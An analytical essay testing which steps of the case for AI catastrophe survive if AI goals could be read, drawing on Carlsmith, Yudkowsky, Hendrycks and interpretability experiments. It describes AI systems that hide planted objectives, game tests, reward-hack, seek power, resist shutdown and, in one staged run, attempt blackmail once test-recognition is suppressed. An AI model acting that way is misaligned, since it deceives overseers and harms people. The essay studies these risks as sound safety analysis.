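# Which parts of the case for AI catastrophe survive if we can inspect what AI systems want

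## What the opacity premise says and what removing it would mean

Many researchers think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. MIRI, a research institute that regards this outcome as close to certain on the present course, points out that hundreds of scientists have endorsed a statement calling the reduction of that risk a global priority. Many of the arguments behind this worry assume that nobody can check what a trained AI system is really aiming at. If somebody could, some of the arguments would lose a step they need, and others would be unaffected. To sort them, we need to specify what "check" means, because people use the word for at least four different things.

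### Why a trained model is opaque

An ordinary program does what it does because a person wrote it that way. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a video game character who speaks a line because a programmer put it there. Similarly, the engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, could have explained the meaning of every number inside it, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of advanced AI.

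A modern language model is made differently. It is a neural network, made up of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how the weights get their values. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. In a later stage, people or automatic checks reward some outputs and penalise others, and the weights are adjusted again. The result is a file of billions of numbers that a computer can use to summarise a contract or write working software.

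Developers choose the data, the architecture and the scoring rule, but nobody writes a goal into that file. Whatever the network ends up pursuing is a by-product of adjustments that raised the score. Amodei compares this to growing a plant on a trellis, where the gardener picks the species and the support but can't predict the exact shape.

An AI system is opaque in this sense because almost nobody can say what the numbers inside it mean. The numbers themselves are not secret, since a developer can print out every weight and every activation (the numbers that flow through the network while it works on a particular input). Neuroscientists would love to have that kind of access to a brain.

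Watching what the system does, instead of studying its numbers, may not reveal its goal, because different goals can produce the same good behaviour. Bengio and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. During training, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had required the same moves, so no one could have told the two goals apart, even with a perfect record of the agent's behaviour up to then.

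The coin experiment involved an unnoticed ambiguity, not deceit. A more worrying possibility is that a system behaves well because it is being observed. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this case formally. If a system's behaviour can depend on signs that it is being tested, then passing any finite set of tests shows only that it belongs to the class of systems that comply under those conditions. That class can include systems that would behave differently under other conditions. Tests still expose failures and put limits on behaviour within the range they cover. The condition is plausible, since Bengio and colleagues report that leading models have started to show in experiments that they can distinguish an evaluation from real use. Amodei likens testing for deceit from the outside to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one, where the answer may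 teach you something but you wouldn't rely on it.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the evidence for deliberate scheming as limited and often anecdotal. The worry about opacity remains, because it requires only that nobody could rule out hidden goals in present systems.

### The premise, and the terms it needs

A system is *misaligned* if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any tendency to use its abilities against human intentions, values or norms, but the narrower sense suits a discussion of hidden goals. *Interpretability* research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, usually in plain language.

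Anyone can read a model's chain of thought, but that may not solve the opacity problem, because the text may not reflect the reasoning that led to the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that researchers can't measure how closely the two match directly, because doing so would require a perfect reading of the model's internal computation. They would therefore need to have solved inspection already to know how far to trust the text.

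It is contentious whether an AI system wants anything, but *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) offers a minimal sense of "goal" that avoids the dispute. Roughly, a system has something as a goal when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its model of the world were correct. In this sense, we can say a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees without crediting it with a mind. This sense is enough for questions about danger, which depend on the outcomes a system steers towards.

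The opacity premise can now be put exactly: **at present, nobody can verify the goals of a trained AI system, either by watching its behaviour or by looking inside it.**

The premise is about an AI system's goals, not its abilities, which developers can often measure fairly well, and it leaves open whether those goals are good or bad. It also allows that we may have evidence about the goals, even a lot of it, without being able to verify them. The premise's claim about behaviour rests on an argument of principle, at least for systems that can recognise a test. Its claim about looking inside is less durable, because it describes the current state of a young science and a good enough instrument would make it false. Supposing that inspection works means supposing that this second claim no longer holds.

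People often confuse the opacity premise with a stronger claim. In his essay for MIRI, for example, Yudkowsky says that nobody has a general method for putting particular inner properties into a system or for verifying that they are there. The opacity premise is only the part about verifying. Someone could reject it entirely and still accept that nobody has a general method for putting those properties in.

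The opacity premise does not imply catastrophe by itself. AI Impacts' *argument for ai x risk from powerful black boxes* adds that systems nobody understands are more likely to have unwanted effects than systems people do understand, and that these effects may be catastrophic if the systems are powerful. It also raises two objections. Drug developers also work largely by trial and error, with little grasp of mechanism, and the argument does not indicate how much the lack of understanding adds to the risk. The second objection seems right, and it is a reason to examine the catastrophe arguments one at a time. The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks because, unlike a drug, an AI system that can recognise a test might behave differently during it.

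### Four things that "inspection became possible" could mean

Suppose the owner of a furniture company hands purchasing over to an AI system, which compares quotes, negotiates by email, places orders and pays bills. The owner judges it by a quarterly score that combines invoice prices with the share of deliveries that arrive on time. The score is excellent for a year, but in March the system buys oak from a supplier who charges more than a rival, and the owner wants to know why.

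The first level of inspection is reading the system's reasoning in one episode. The owner reads its reasoning about the March order and finds that the rival had delivered late twice and that another delay would have stopped the workshop. This explains the March order but not what the system wants in general, because late deliveries hurt both the business and the quarterly score. A system trying to lower the firm's real costs would have reasoned identically to one trying to raise the quarterly score, so the ambiguity in the coin problem remains even when the owner can read the reasoning.

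Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from standing dispositions, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, the active attitudes are in the activations and the standing dispositions are in the weights. A reading of one episode therefore shows the attitudes that were active during that episode.

Even that is hard. Chalmers observes that if an inspector sees that the ideas of killing and of humans are active in a model, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. In the furniture firm, activity that stands for "hidden fee" could belong to a plan to accept one or to a routine check for one. The inspector needs to know the whole thought and the role it plays, such as goal, belief or supposition. Chalmers proposes a "thought log" that would record these thoughts and their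 roles over time. In his toy example, a chess program's log lists the goal of winning, an 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move.

Reading the chain of thought is the closest thing to this that developers use daily. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why it works as well as it does. In the usual design of language model, any long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory, so some of the real reasoning on hard tasks must appear there. The paper also warns that when a task doesn't force the model to write its steps down, harmless-looking text is not strong evidence of safety, because the incriminating reasoning may have happened in the activations. Level one, taken strictly, means a reading that doesn't miss such reasoning.

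**Level two is reading the goals a system pursues across situations.** This lets the owner foresee trouble that hasn't happened yet. Suppose the reading shows that the system pursues a high quarterly score, and holds down the firm's costs only where that raises the score. If a supplier ever offers to cut the invoice price and recover the money through a separate service charge, the system will accept as long as deliveries stay punctual, because the score counts the invoice price but not the service charge. If the reading instead shows that the system pursues low real costs, whether or not anyone checks, the owner can stop worrying about tricks with the score. In the coin experiment, a reading at this level would have revealed the goal "go to that spot" before anybody moved the coin.

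Knowing a system's goals would still leave much unknown. Action depends on beliefs as well as goals, so a system with exactly the right goal and a false belief about a sawmill will still place bad orders. Whether a given system pursues stable goals at all is an open research question. Inspection might instead find a collection of habits, some of which serve the firm and some of which raise the score, and a reliable method would have to report those habits rather than reduce them to a single goal. The owner would also learn only the goals of the system running today.

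**The third level is forecasting how goals will carry over to greater abilities and to successor systems.** Suppose that next year the software vendor replaces the purchasing system with a far more capable one, trained further from the same starting point. The new system can draft contracts, set up subsidiaries and negotiate to buy a sawmill. At this level, we would need to predict whether it will still pursue low real costs. Further training may have changed the goal, or the same goal may lead to new behavior. The old system had only three suppliers and an email account to work with, and there may be no fact about what it would have done with options it could not represent.

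Researchers disagree about how bad this problem is. In an essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that we should expect an AI's goals to diverge from what it was trained for as its ability grows. Training corrects false beliefs because they conflict with reality, but it doesn't correct a goal that fits the scoring rule in every case tested, however badly that goal fits elsewhere. His example is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors only on reproductive success, and their descendants went to the Moon and invented contraception.

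That is one case, as he admits, and Bengio and colleagues judge that the evidence is still too thin to determine whether and how the tendencies of today's systems would scale up. The analogy also leaves out an important difference between natural selection and a developer who can read goals. The developer could read them again after each round of training and would have less need of a forecast. This works if ability grows in steps small enough that the developer can stop and read the goals between them. In its essay, MIRI instead anticipates sharp jumps that break several safeguards together, and problems that first appear at a level of ability where a failure is already fatal. Much of the dispute about level three is about how large the steps will be, which a tool for reading goals can't settle.

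**At level four, the owner can set the goals at will.** The purchasing system pursues whatever the owner specifies, even after an upgrade, though the owner still wouldn't know whether the specification was wise. This goes beyond inspection and would amount to solving the alignment problem. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines that problem as getting extremely capable AI systems to steer in an intended direction, in practice and without catastrophe, even when they can find strategies their creators never considered. According to the same page, being able to read what goes on inside an AI system doesn't give you the power to arrange it as you like.

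Reading an AI system's goals could help developers set them. Amodei pictures developers working like doctors, who scan a patient, prescribe a treatment and scan again to see whether it worked. But he warns that developers should be very hesitant to train a model directly on what the scan shows, because the scan's usefulness depends on training not having shaped its results. He adds that even repeated checks during one training run gradually make the scan less reliable. It is therefore hard to know in advance how much a tool for reading goals would help with setting them.

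This report supposes level two, that someone can reliably establish which goals a given system pursues in ordinary work, under test and when unobserved. Of the four levels, this is the least demanding one at which the opacity premise is false. Level one alone leaves the premise intact, because a clean episode doesn't verify a goal. Assuming level three would mean taking a side in a live dispute, and assuming level four would mean treating the alignment problem as already solved.

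Level two is also an assumption only about what people know. Suppose the furniture maker learns in March that the purchasing system pursues a high score rather than lower costs for the firm. March is the busy season, the old purchasing clerk has left, and the score is still excellent. Level two assumes nothing about what the owner does with this finding.

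## Which steps of the catastrophe arguments rely on hidden goals

We can test whether an argument needs the opacity premise by replacing the premise with its negation, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the conclusion still follows. Here we assume level two, where someone can reliably read a system's goals. Developers still train systems as they do now, still have rivals and investors, and are still free to ignore what they read.

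An argument for catastrophe can rely on opacity either to keep a danger from being noticed or to help create it. The furniture company's purchasing system pursues a high quarterly score instead of low costs. Training rewarded the score, so the system would have that goal even if the owner could read all its thoughts. Opacity only kept the owner from noticing. Now suppose the system has worked out that the owner will replace it if he catches it padding the score, so it behaves impeccably until it controls the firm's bank account. That plan depends on the owner being unable to read it, so opacity helps create the danger. If the owner reads the plan and hands over the account anyway, the problem is his recklessness instead of the system's deceit, and we need a different argument to explain it.

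A step in an argument *falls* if it no longer follows once we can read an AI system's goals. It *weakens* if it now follows only in some cases, or only with an added assumption, usually that someone learns of a bad goal and proceeds anyway. It *stands* if it follows just as it did before. A step that stands can still be wrong, because we are testing only whether it relies on hidden goals.

### Carlsmith's six premises

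*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) presents the case for catastrophe as six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some task that brings power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans.

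1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, on the order of a trillion dollars or more.
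5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, which means roughly that it will destroy humanity's long-term potential.

The premises about feasibility and incentives still hold if we can inspect what AI systems want. Carlsmith points out that developers can train bigger models without being able to interpret them, and can probably sell them too. If anything, inspection would increase the incentive to deploy, since customers would presumably pay more for a system whose goals someone had checked.

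The premise about difficulty is more complicated, because Carlsmith supports it in several ways. One is that developers often train a system on a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, people rated how well a simulated hand grasped an object, and the system learned to place the hand so that it only looked to them as if it were grasping the object. Another is that a system can learn the wrong goal even when the training target is exactly right, as in the coin experiment. Carlsmith gives a second-hand example of a simulated world in which trees gave shelter from predators. The agents that evolved there became so attached to trees that, past reproductive age, they starved to death rather than leave them.

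Opacity did not cause any of these failures, but it does contribute to another difficulty Carlsmith describes, that a system may work against the tests. To stop digital organisms from replicating too fast, the computer scientist Charles Ofria measured each mutant in an isolated environment and deleted those that replicated faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there. When he randomised the test, they evolved to pass it part of the time. A developer who can read a system's goals doesn't need a test that the system can't evade, because the developer no longer has to judge the system by its test performance.

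Carlsmith says that mechanistic understanding isn't the fundamental issue, because an agent much cleverer than we are might still be very hard to predict. He is right about individual actions. You can know that a chess grandmaster wants to win and have no idea what her next move will be. But you do know what outcome she is working toward, and knowing that about an AI system may be more useful than predicting its actions when deciding whether to switch it on.

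Inspection weakens the difficulty premise. Suppose one training run in twenty produces a system with an acceptable goal, and all twenty systems pass every behavioural test. Today the developer would have to pick one at random. With inspection, the developer could train all twenty and keep the acceptable one, which would be very expensive for a large model but possible. This wouldn't work if the rate were one in a million, or if every run went wrong in the same way. Nobody knows the actual rate.

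The fourth premise is that people will deploy systems that go on to seek power. To explain why anyone would do this, Carlsmith separates what decision-makers believe about the system from what they stand to gain or lose by deploying it. Inspection corrects the beliefs, but it doesn't remove the incentives of profit, prestige and competition.

Carlsmith illustrates how strong the motives for using a dangerous AI system could be with a thought experiment in which scientists engineer chimpanzees much cleverer than humans and reward them with food and entertainment for intellectual work. The chimps can design vaccines and plan winning election campaigns, but they would take power if that got them more food. Carlsmith expects that somebody will use them anyway in a pandemic or a close Senate race. This could happen even if everyone involved understood what the chimps want.

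The story leaves out the possibility that inspection could let developers find a system with better goals and similar abilities. Most customers would then have little reason to choose the dangerous one. So this premise weakens too, by an amount that depends on how much more the safer system costs and how much worse it performs.

The fifth premise, about scaling, relies partly on concealment. Carlsmith thinks people may well catch and correct misbehaving systems, but he worries about those that behave well for a long time after deployment because an open grab for power isn't yet worth the risk. Inspection exposes these systems while they wait. It helps much less with a system that has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers, since knowing its goal doesn't reveal where the copies are. Most of the routes to power he lists, such as money, computing resources and automated factories,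 would be just as useful to a system whose goals were public knowledge. Inspection weakens this premise mainly by letting people intervene earlier.

The final premise stands because it is mostly a judgement about value. Inspection could still bear on it slightly, because Carlsmith allows that losing power to AI systems would be less bad if those systems went on to create a good future. Inspecting their goals would give evidence of whether they would.

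So inspection refutes none of the six premises, but it makes the middle three less likely. Since the case needs all six, and Carlsmith's overall estimate combines a probability for each, three modest reductions could together lower that estimate a lot. But the reductions aren't independent, because all three depend on people learning about a bad goal and acting on it. If people don't act, most of the reduction in all three disappears.

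### The list in "AGI Ruin"

*AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's essay for MIRI, is a numbered list of difficulties. Although the removal test can defeat a chain of premises by removing just one, removing a difficulty from this list leaves the others in place.

Item 25 is nearly the same as the premise that AI systems are opaque. Yudkowsky writes that we have no idea what is going on inside the matrices of numbers, and that graphs of where a model is directing its attention don't show whether it was planning to kill you. This item no longer holds if we can inspect what AI systems want. Neither does the part of item 17 about verifying a system's inner properties, but the part about putting those properties into the system is unaffected.

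In item 31, Yudkowsky argues that a system aware of its own situation can choose its outputs to deceive people, so they can't determine what it is really like from its behaviour. That would still be true if developers could read the system's goals, but they would no longer have to judge those goals by its behaviour. They might still have to judge its abilities that way. Yudkowsky mentions a system that hides how clever it is, and reading its goals might reveal that it was hiding something, but not how much.

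In item 33, the fourth item about what goes on inside these systems, Yudkowsky expects an AI's thoughts to be so alien that they wouldn't translate into human terms even if we could see them. If he is right, reliable inspection is impossible. That is a reason to doubt that we can inspect what AI systems want, but it doesn't tell us what would follow if we could.

Some of Yudkowsky's other items don't mention hidden goals. In item 4, he argues that the world can't simply decide not to build dangerous AI, because the necessary chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. He guesses that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. This argument holds even if we can inspect what AI systems want.

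Item 23 is the claim that resistance to correction comes naturally to a system that plans towards goals. A robot can't fetch coffee once it is switched off, and almost any other goal gives a system the same reason to stay on. Researchers at MIRI looked for a formula describing an agent that accepts being switched off but doesn't try to cause it, and they never found a consistent one. Reading an agent's goals wouldn't supply that formula, so the claim survives inspection. But inspection could let developers discover the resistance while the system was still too weak to resist successfully.

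Item 16 is less clearly independent of opacity. It is the claim that training a system very hard on an exact target doesn't produce a system that keeps pursuing that target in new circumstances. The claim about training doesn't depend on opacity, but it leads to catastrophe only if someone runs the system, either without knowing that the training failed or despite knowing. Inspection removes the first possibility, so the item becomes a weaker argument for catastrophe.

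Item 3 matters most, because Yudkowsky writes that practically all of the real lethality comes from it. Engineers usually learn from failures, but item 3 is the claim that they can't do this with dangerously capable AI because a failure would kill everyone, so the first such system has to be right.

A "try" in this argument means running the system and finding out what it does. If a developer can instead find a bad goal by inspection, before the system can act on it, they lose a training run and can try again. Success also requires less than people often assume. Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AI that did its job with a less than even chance of killing over a billion people. A developer could meet that standard by recognising and rejecting lethal goals, even if they couldn't recognise an ideal one.

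His list contains several replies to this. In item 10 he suggests that an AI much smarter than people might be dangerous as soon as anyone looks at its outputs, so it could be a threat even while inspectors are examining it. In item 14 he argues that some problems appear only in dangerous conditions. A system doesn't face a real choice about killing its programmers until it is strong enough to succeed, so inspecting a weaker system shows only what that system pursues. In item 15, as mentioned earlier, he expects that abilities will probably jump sharply. If a system goes from harmless to lethal between one inspection and the next, the developer never gets the extra tries.

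These replies are much stronger if the change from safe to lethal is abrupt. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, thinks the assumption of an abrupt change is one of the weak points in their case. They hold that an AI you can safely test operates in a different regime from one that could kill everybody, and they compare relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth. Kraus objects that they don't make clear why they expect the change to be so abrupt. If it isn't, developers could keep using each generation of AI systems to make the next one safer. Inspection strengthens his objection, because it would let developers learn about each generation's goals as well as its behaviour.

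Item 3 therefore depends on opacity more than it appears to. It holds if abilities jump, but it weakens a great deal if they grow in steps small enough to allow inspection between them. Yudkowsky regards item 3 as the main source of danger, so this should matter to his conclusion.

Inspection wouldn't be enough to reverse the conclusion, however, because item 4 limits how long anyone can keep trying. Yudkowsky thinks either constraint alone, a deadline with unlimited safe retries or unlimited time with only one try, would be a terrible challenge by historical standards. At best, inspection removes the limit on retries and leaves the deadline. He believes people could work out which ideas succeed if they had unlimited retries, but he estimates this would take a hundred years, and he expects the rivals to arrive in two.

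### Misuse, races, accidents and rogue systems

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers into four categories by cause: malicious use, races between competitors, failures within organisations, and rogue AIs, meaning systems that pursue goals against our interests.

The argument that people could use AI to cause harm survives inspection because it doesn't rely on hidden goals. In 2022, researchers took an AI system for designing medicines and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. The researchers knew the system's goal because they had set it. Someone who wanted to use such a system for murder could inspect it to confirm that it was working as they intended.

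Races are harder to classify. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superhuman AI weapon if they build it, and a 99 per cent chance of losing a war if they don't. They might well accept the 10 per cent risk, even if losing control meant human extinction. These leaders know they are gambling, so hidden goals don't explain their choice. But the risk is as high as 10 per cent partly because they can't inspect the weapon's goals. If they could read the goals of candidate weapons and reject those with bad ones, the risk might fall.

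A race can also end badly when every system has the goal its makers intended. In September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that an AI in his place could have started a nuclear war. Such an AI might have had the right goal, to retaliate if and only if the enemy attacked, but falsely believed that the enemy had attacked. Inspecting its goals would have revealed no problem. So the argument from races still holds, although inspection makes one of its dangers, loss of control, less likely.

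Hendrycks and colleagues' argument from organisational failure also mostly survives inspection. It covers disasters like Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, along with leaks, theft and companies that suppress bad news. In one of their stories, a company's chief risk officer resigns but keeps quiet because of a non-disparagement agreement, and the company appoints somebody more agreeable. A company like that could bury an inspection report too. They also want developers to provide positive evidence of safety before they train or deploy a system. Nobody can yet fully provide that evidence about a system's goals, but with inspection they could. This would help only if somebody outside the company insisted on it.

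The removal test has more effect on the rogue AI category, but the effect varies across the four mechanisms that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. They compare the first to fail the test, deception, to the Volkswagen scandal, in which engine software produced low emissions only under laboratory test conditions. That trick depended on regulators judging the cars by their exhaust. In the paper's AI story, a system learns to pass its developer's safety tests while keeping a goal of self-preservation, and it turns on people once they depend on it. If the developer could read that goal before deployment, it would have to deploy the system knowingly for this to happen.

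The argument from proxy gaming, in which a system exploits the gap between a measurable target and what people wanted, weakens for the same reason as Carlsmith's premise about difficulty. The argument from power-seeking also weakens. Power would still be useful for almost any ambitious goal, but people could more easily spot the systems that sought it, including those that had come to want it for its own sake, as some people want money.

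Inspection weakens the argument from goal drift, a gradual change in goals after deployment, only if somebody keeps checking. Even repeated checks could miss some drift. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI agents that imitate and compete with each other could develop collective goals that nobody planned, and an inspector who examined the agents one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

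Hendrycks and colleagues observe that rogue AIs are a risk unique to AI, while the other three categories are familiar from many high-risk technologies. Inspection would help most with rogue AIs. The remaining dangers would be more like those of nuclear power or synthetic biology, which are still serious.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

Some arguments for catastrophe don't involve a rogue system. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system abruptly destroys or cripples humanity, with an accumulative one. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI interact over a long period and weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

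Her illustration takes place in 2035. People use AI to flood public life with fake videos and tailored propaganda, and governments use it to watch their citizens, who start to censor themselves. Trading algorithms make markets more volatile. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks to attack infrastructure. Then a cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents, markets crash, riots follow, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

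The accumulation hypothesis survives even if we can inspect AI systems' goals, because this sequence involves almost no hidden ones. The systems mostly do what somebody asked of them or fail in ordinary ways. The criminals' networks can act on their own to some extent, so inspection could in principle matter there, but the criminals are unlikely to arrange it. Kasirzadeh's list of six social risks from AI does include a lack of transparency and accountability, but she applies this to the owners of AI systems as well as the systems, and reading a system's goals would reveal little about its owner.

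The accumulative argument is also one of the less well supported ones considered here. Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is tightly connected. She cites the COVID-19 pandemic, in which a local health crisis quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread fast, but not that a collapse would be permanent, because the world recovered. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less likely than the decisive one, and she calls for computer simulations to test it. Until they are run, we learn little about how worried to be from the fact that the argument does not depend on the opacity premise.

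### How each step fares

| Argument | Step | If goals are readable |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Powerful planning systems are feasible, and people have incentives to build them | Stands |
| Carlsmith | Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build | Weakens: developers can discard the failures |
| Carlsmith | Deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage | Weakens: someone has to deploy them knowingly or lose control of them earlier |
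| Carlsmith | Power-seeking grows until humanity loses power | Weakens: people can intervene earlier |
| Carlsmith | Losing power is an existential catastrophe | Stands |
| MIRI, item 3 | There is only one critical try | Weakens if abilities grow in small steps; stands if they jump |
| MIRI, item 4 | Many actors will be able to build dangerous AI | Stands |
| MIRI, item 16 | Training on a target does not instil it | Weakens as a step towards catastrophe; stands as a claim about training |
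| MIRI, item 17 | Nobody can instil or verify inner properties | Falls for verifying; stands for instilling |
| MIRI, item 23 | Goal-directed systems resist correction | Stands |
| MIRI, item 25 | Nobody knows what is going on inside | Falls |
| MIRI, item 31 | Behaviour can deceive observers | Falls for goals; stands for abilities |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Stands |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Races between competitors | Stands, with a lower risk of losing control |
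| Hendrycks and colleagues | Organisational failure | Stands for the most part |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue AI through deception | Falls |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue AI through proxy gaming, goal drift or power-seeking | Weakens |
| Kasirzadeh | Smaller harms accumulate until society collapses | Stands |

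## The view that most of the danger comes from not being able to look inside

Amodei, who runs a company that builds the systems he is worried about, makes the strongest case for this view. In an April 2025 essay, he writes that many of the risks people associate with generative AI ultimately result from its opacity, and would be much easier to address if we could interpret the models.

However, he claims only that "many" of the risks come from opacity and that they would be "easier to address" without it, which falls well short of saying that most of the danger comes from opacity or that inspection would solve the problem. The stronger claim requires that the risks from opacity also be the biggest. Someone who thinks misaligned systems are the main threat will readily accept this, but someone who mainly fears what a dictator could do with an obedient AI will not.

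Still, opacity may matter more than a count of the risks suggests, because almost every remedy for a bad goal starts with somebody knowing about it. Once the furniture maker learns that his purchasing system is pursuing the quarterly score, he can rewrite the score, check for service charges or hire another clerk. Until then he has no reason to do any of this. Developers and regulators likewise have no reason to act on a fault that nobody has found.

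### How inspection would lower the risk

The most direct benefit is finding faults before release. Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" with a high probability of detecting a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around a model's safeguards. The scan is meant to detect such tendencies directly, whereas developers now discover them only if a test happens to trigger them or they cause trouble after release.

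If the vendor retrains the purchasing system until it stops accepting hidden service charges in tests, the system may care about the firm's real costs, or it may only have learned which charges the vendor checks. A second scan could show which, provided the vendor had kept scan results out of training, as Amodei advises. The scan would not ensure that the retraining worked.

Inspection could also settle the argument over whether training would produce deceptive, power-seeking systems. When Amodei wrote, the case that it would was mostly theoretical, and some people found it thoroughly compelling while others found it laughable. He sympathised with both. Experimenters had got models to lie, but only by steering their training in somewhat artificial ways, and the cheating seen in real use looked to him more degenerate than dangerous. Nobody had evidence that a general intent to deceive people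 for power had arisen naturally. He thinks that's because we can't catch a model thinking such thoughts.

Amodei has in mind using inspection to prove that the danger is real, but anyone who holds this view has to accept that inspection could also produce evidence against the danger. If inspectors read the goals of many capable models and kept finding no dangerous goals, the sceptics would have the better case.

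Amodei's claim about misuse is less convincing. Developers put filters on their models, users find tricks that get past them, and the only way to discover such a trick is to try it. Amodei suggests that if we could look inside models, we might block all of these tricks systematically and list the dangerous knowledge a model holds. But that requires seeing what a model knows and how its safeguards fail, which a tool that reads only goals wouldn't show. Such a tool would also do little to prevent misuse of open-weight models, whose parameters are published so that anyone can run and alter them. Amodei notes that people can remove the guardrails from these models.

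Finally, a developer with a lead over its rivals could use some of that time to inspect its systems. Amodei supports restricting exports of advanced chips to China partly for this reason. He thinks a lead of one or two years could decide whether a working scan exists when the most powerful systems arrive. If the US and China build those systems at the same time, he expects competition to prevent any slowdown.

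He doubts that companies within democracies would slow down even with a lead, given how much money is at stake. He thinks truly compelling evidence of danger would make slowing down "just barely possible", and that interpretability is the most likely source of this evidence. The plan is somewhat circular, since the time needed to develop the scan may come only after it has found something. But a fairly crude instrument might find the first alarming case, so early, partial results matter a lot.

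### The evidence from planted goals

Most individual neurons in a language model respond to a mix of unrelated concepts. Researchers use a technique called a sparse autoencoder to find combinations of neurons that correspond to a single concept. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million such combinations in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, although he suspects that even a small model contains a billion or more. Researchers can also trace some of the steps between concepts. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activates the concept "Texas" before answering "Austin".

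None of this is yet a way to find a model's goal. To test whether it could help, Anthropic ran an auditing experiment. A "red team" gave a model a hidden fault, and several "blue teams" tried to identify it.

Reward models are automatic judges that score a language model's answers during training. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), the red team trained its model to believe that reward models had certain odd biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate or answers that recommend bottled water. The model learned to cater to those biases and to conceal this from users. The experiment covered both black-box access, where auditors see only a model's inputs and outputs, and white-box access, where they can also examine its internals.

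Amodei reports that multiple blue teams found the fault and that some of them productively used interpretability tools. That is encouraging, because the model had learned to hide its objective. But he doesn't say how much the tools added to what the teams could have discovered by questioning the model. He presents the exercise as practical experience and says the methods still need to scale.

Gurnee and colleagues later studied the same model with a new tool, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, they measured how a small change to the model's state there (its activations) affects the words it is likely to produce, now or later, and averaged the effect over a thousand ordinary texts. The result is a matrix J, the average of ∂h_final/∂h, where h is the state at that layer and h_final is the state at the last one. Multiplying a state by J, and then applying the model's usual last step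 for turning a state into word scores, gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say at some point, whether or not it ever says them.

They applied the lens to the model with the planted objective just as it began to answer a question. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 on every kind of prompt they tried, including neutral ones such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the planted objective. An older version of the technique found neither word in the model with the objective. This result goes beyond reading one episode of reasoning, because the same sign of the goal appeared on prompts unrelated to it. It still falls far short of level two, where an inspector could say what the goal is and rule out others.

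Their second test used a model that had read synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks and then practised on real tasks. It learned to cheat and began to misbehave in broader ways that nobody had trained it to. Further safety training fixed its behaviour in conversation but not in longer programming jobs. When the researchers asked it for a routine program to check credit card numbers, the lens showed "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick" at the start of its reply. For an ordinary model, the list at the same point included "code", "request" and "prompt".

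### What internal evidence has added to safety checks

Inspection can also change how we interpret a good result on a behavioural test. Gurnee and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that the executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before it had written anything. When the researchers removed the patterns associated with recognising a test, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7 per cent.

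A developer relying on behaviour alone would have recorded a perfect score. That score depended partly on the model recognising the test, but not entirely, because the altered model still refused in the large majority of runs, often on ethical grounds. The 13 attempts came from the altered model, so the 7 per cent is not an estimate of how often the unaltered model would blackmail someone.

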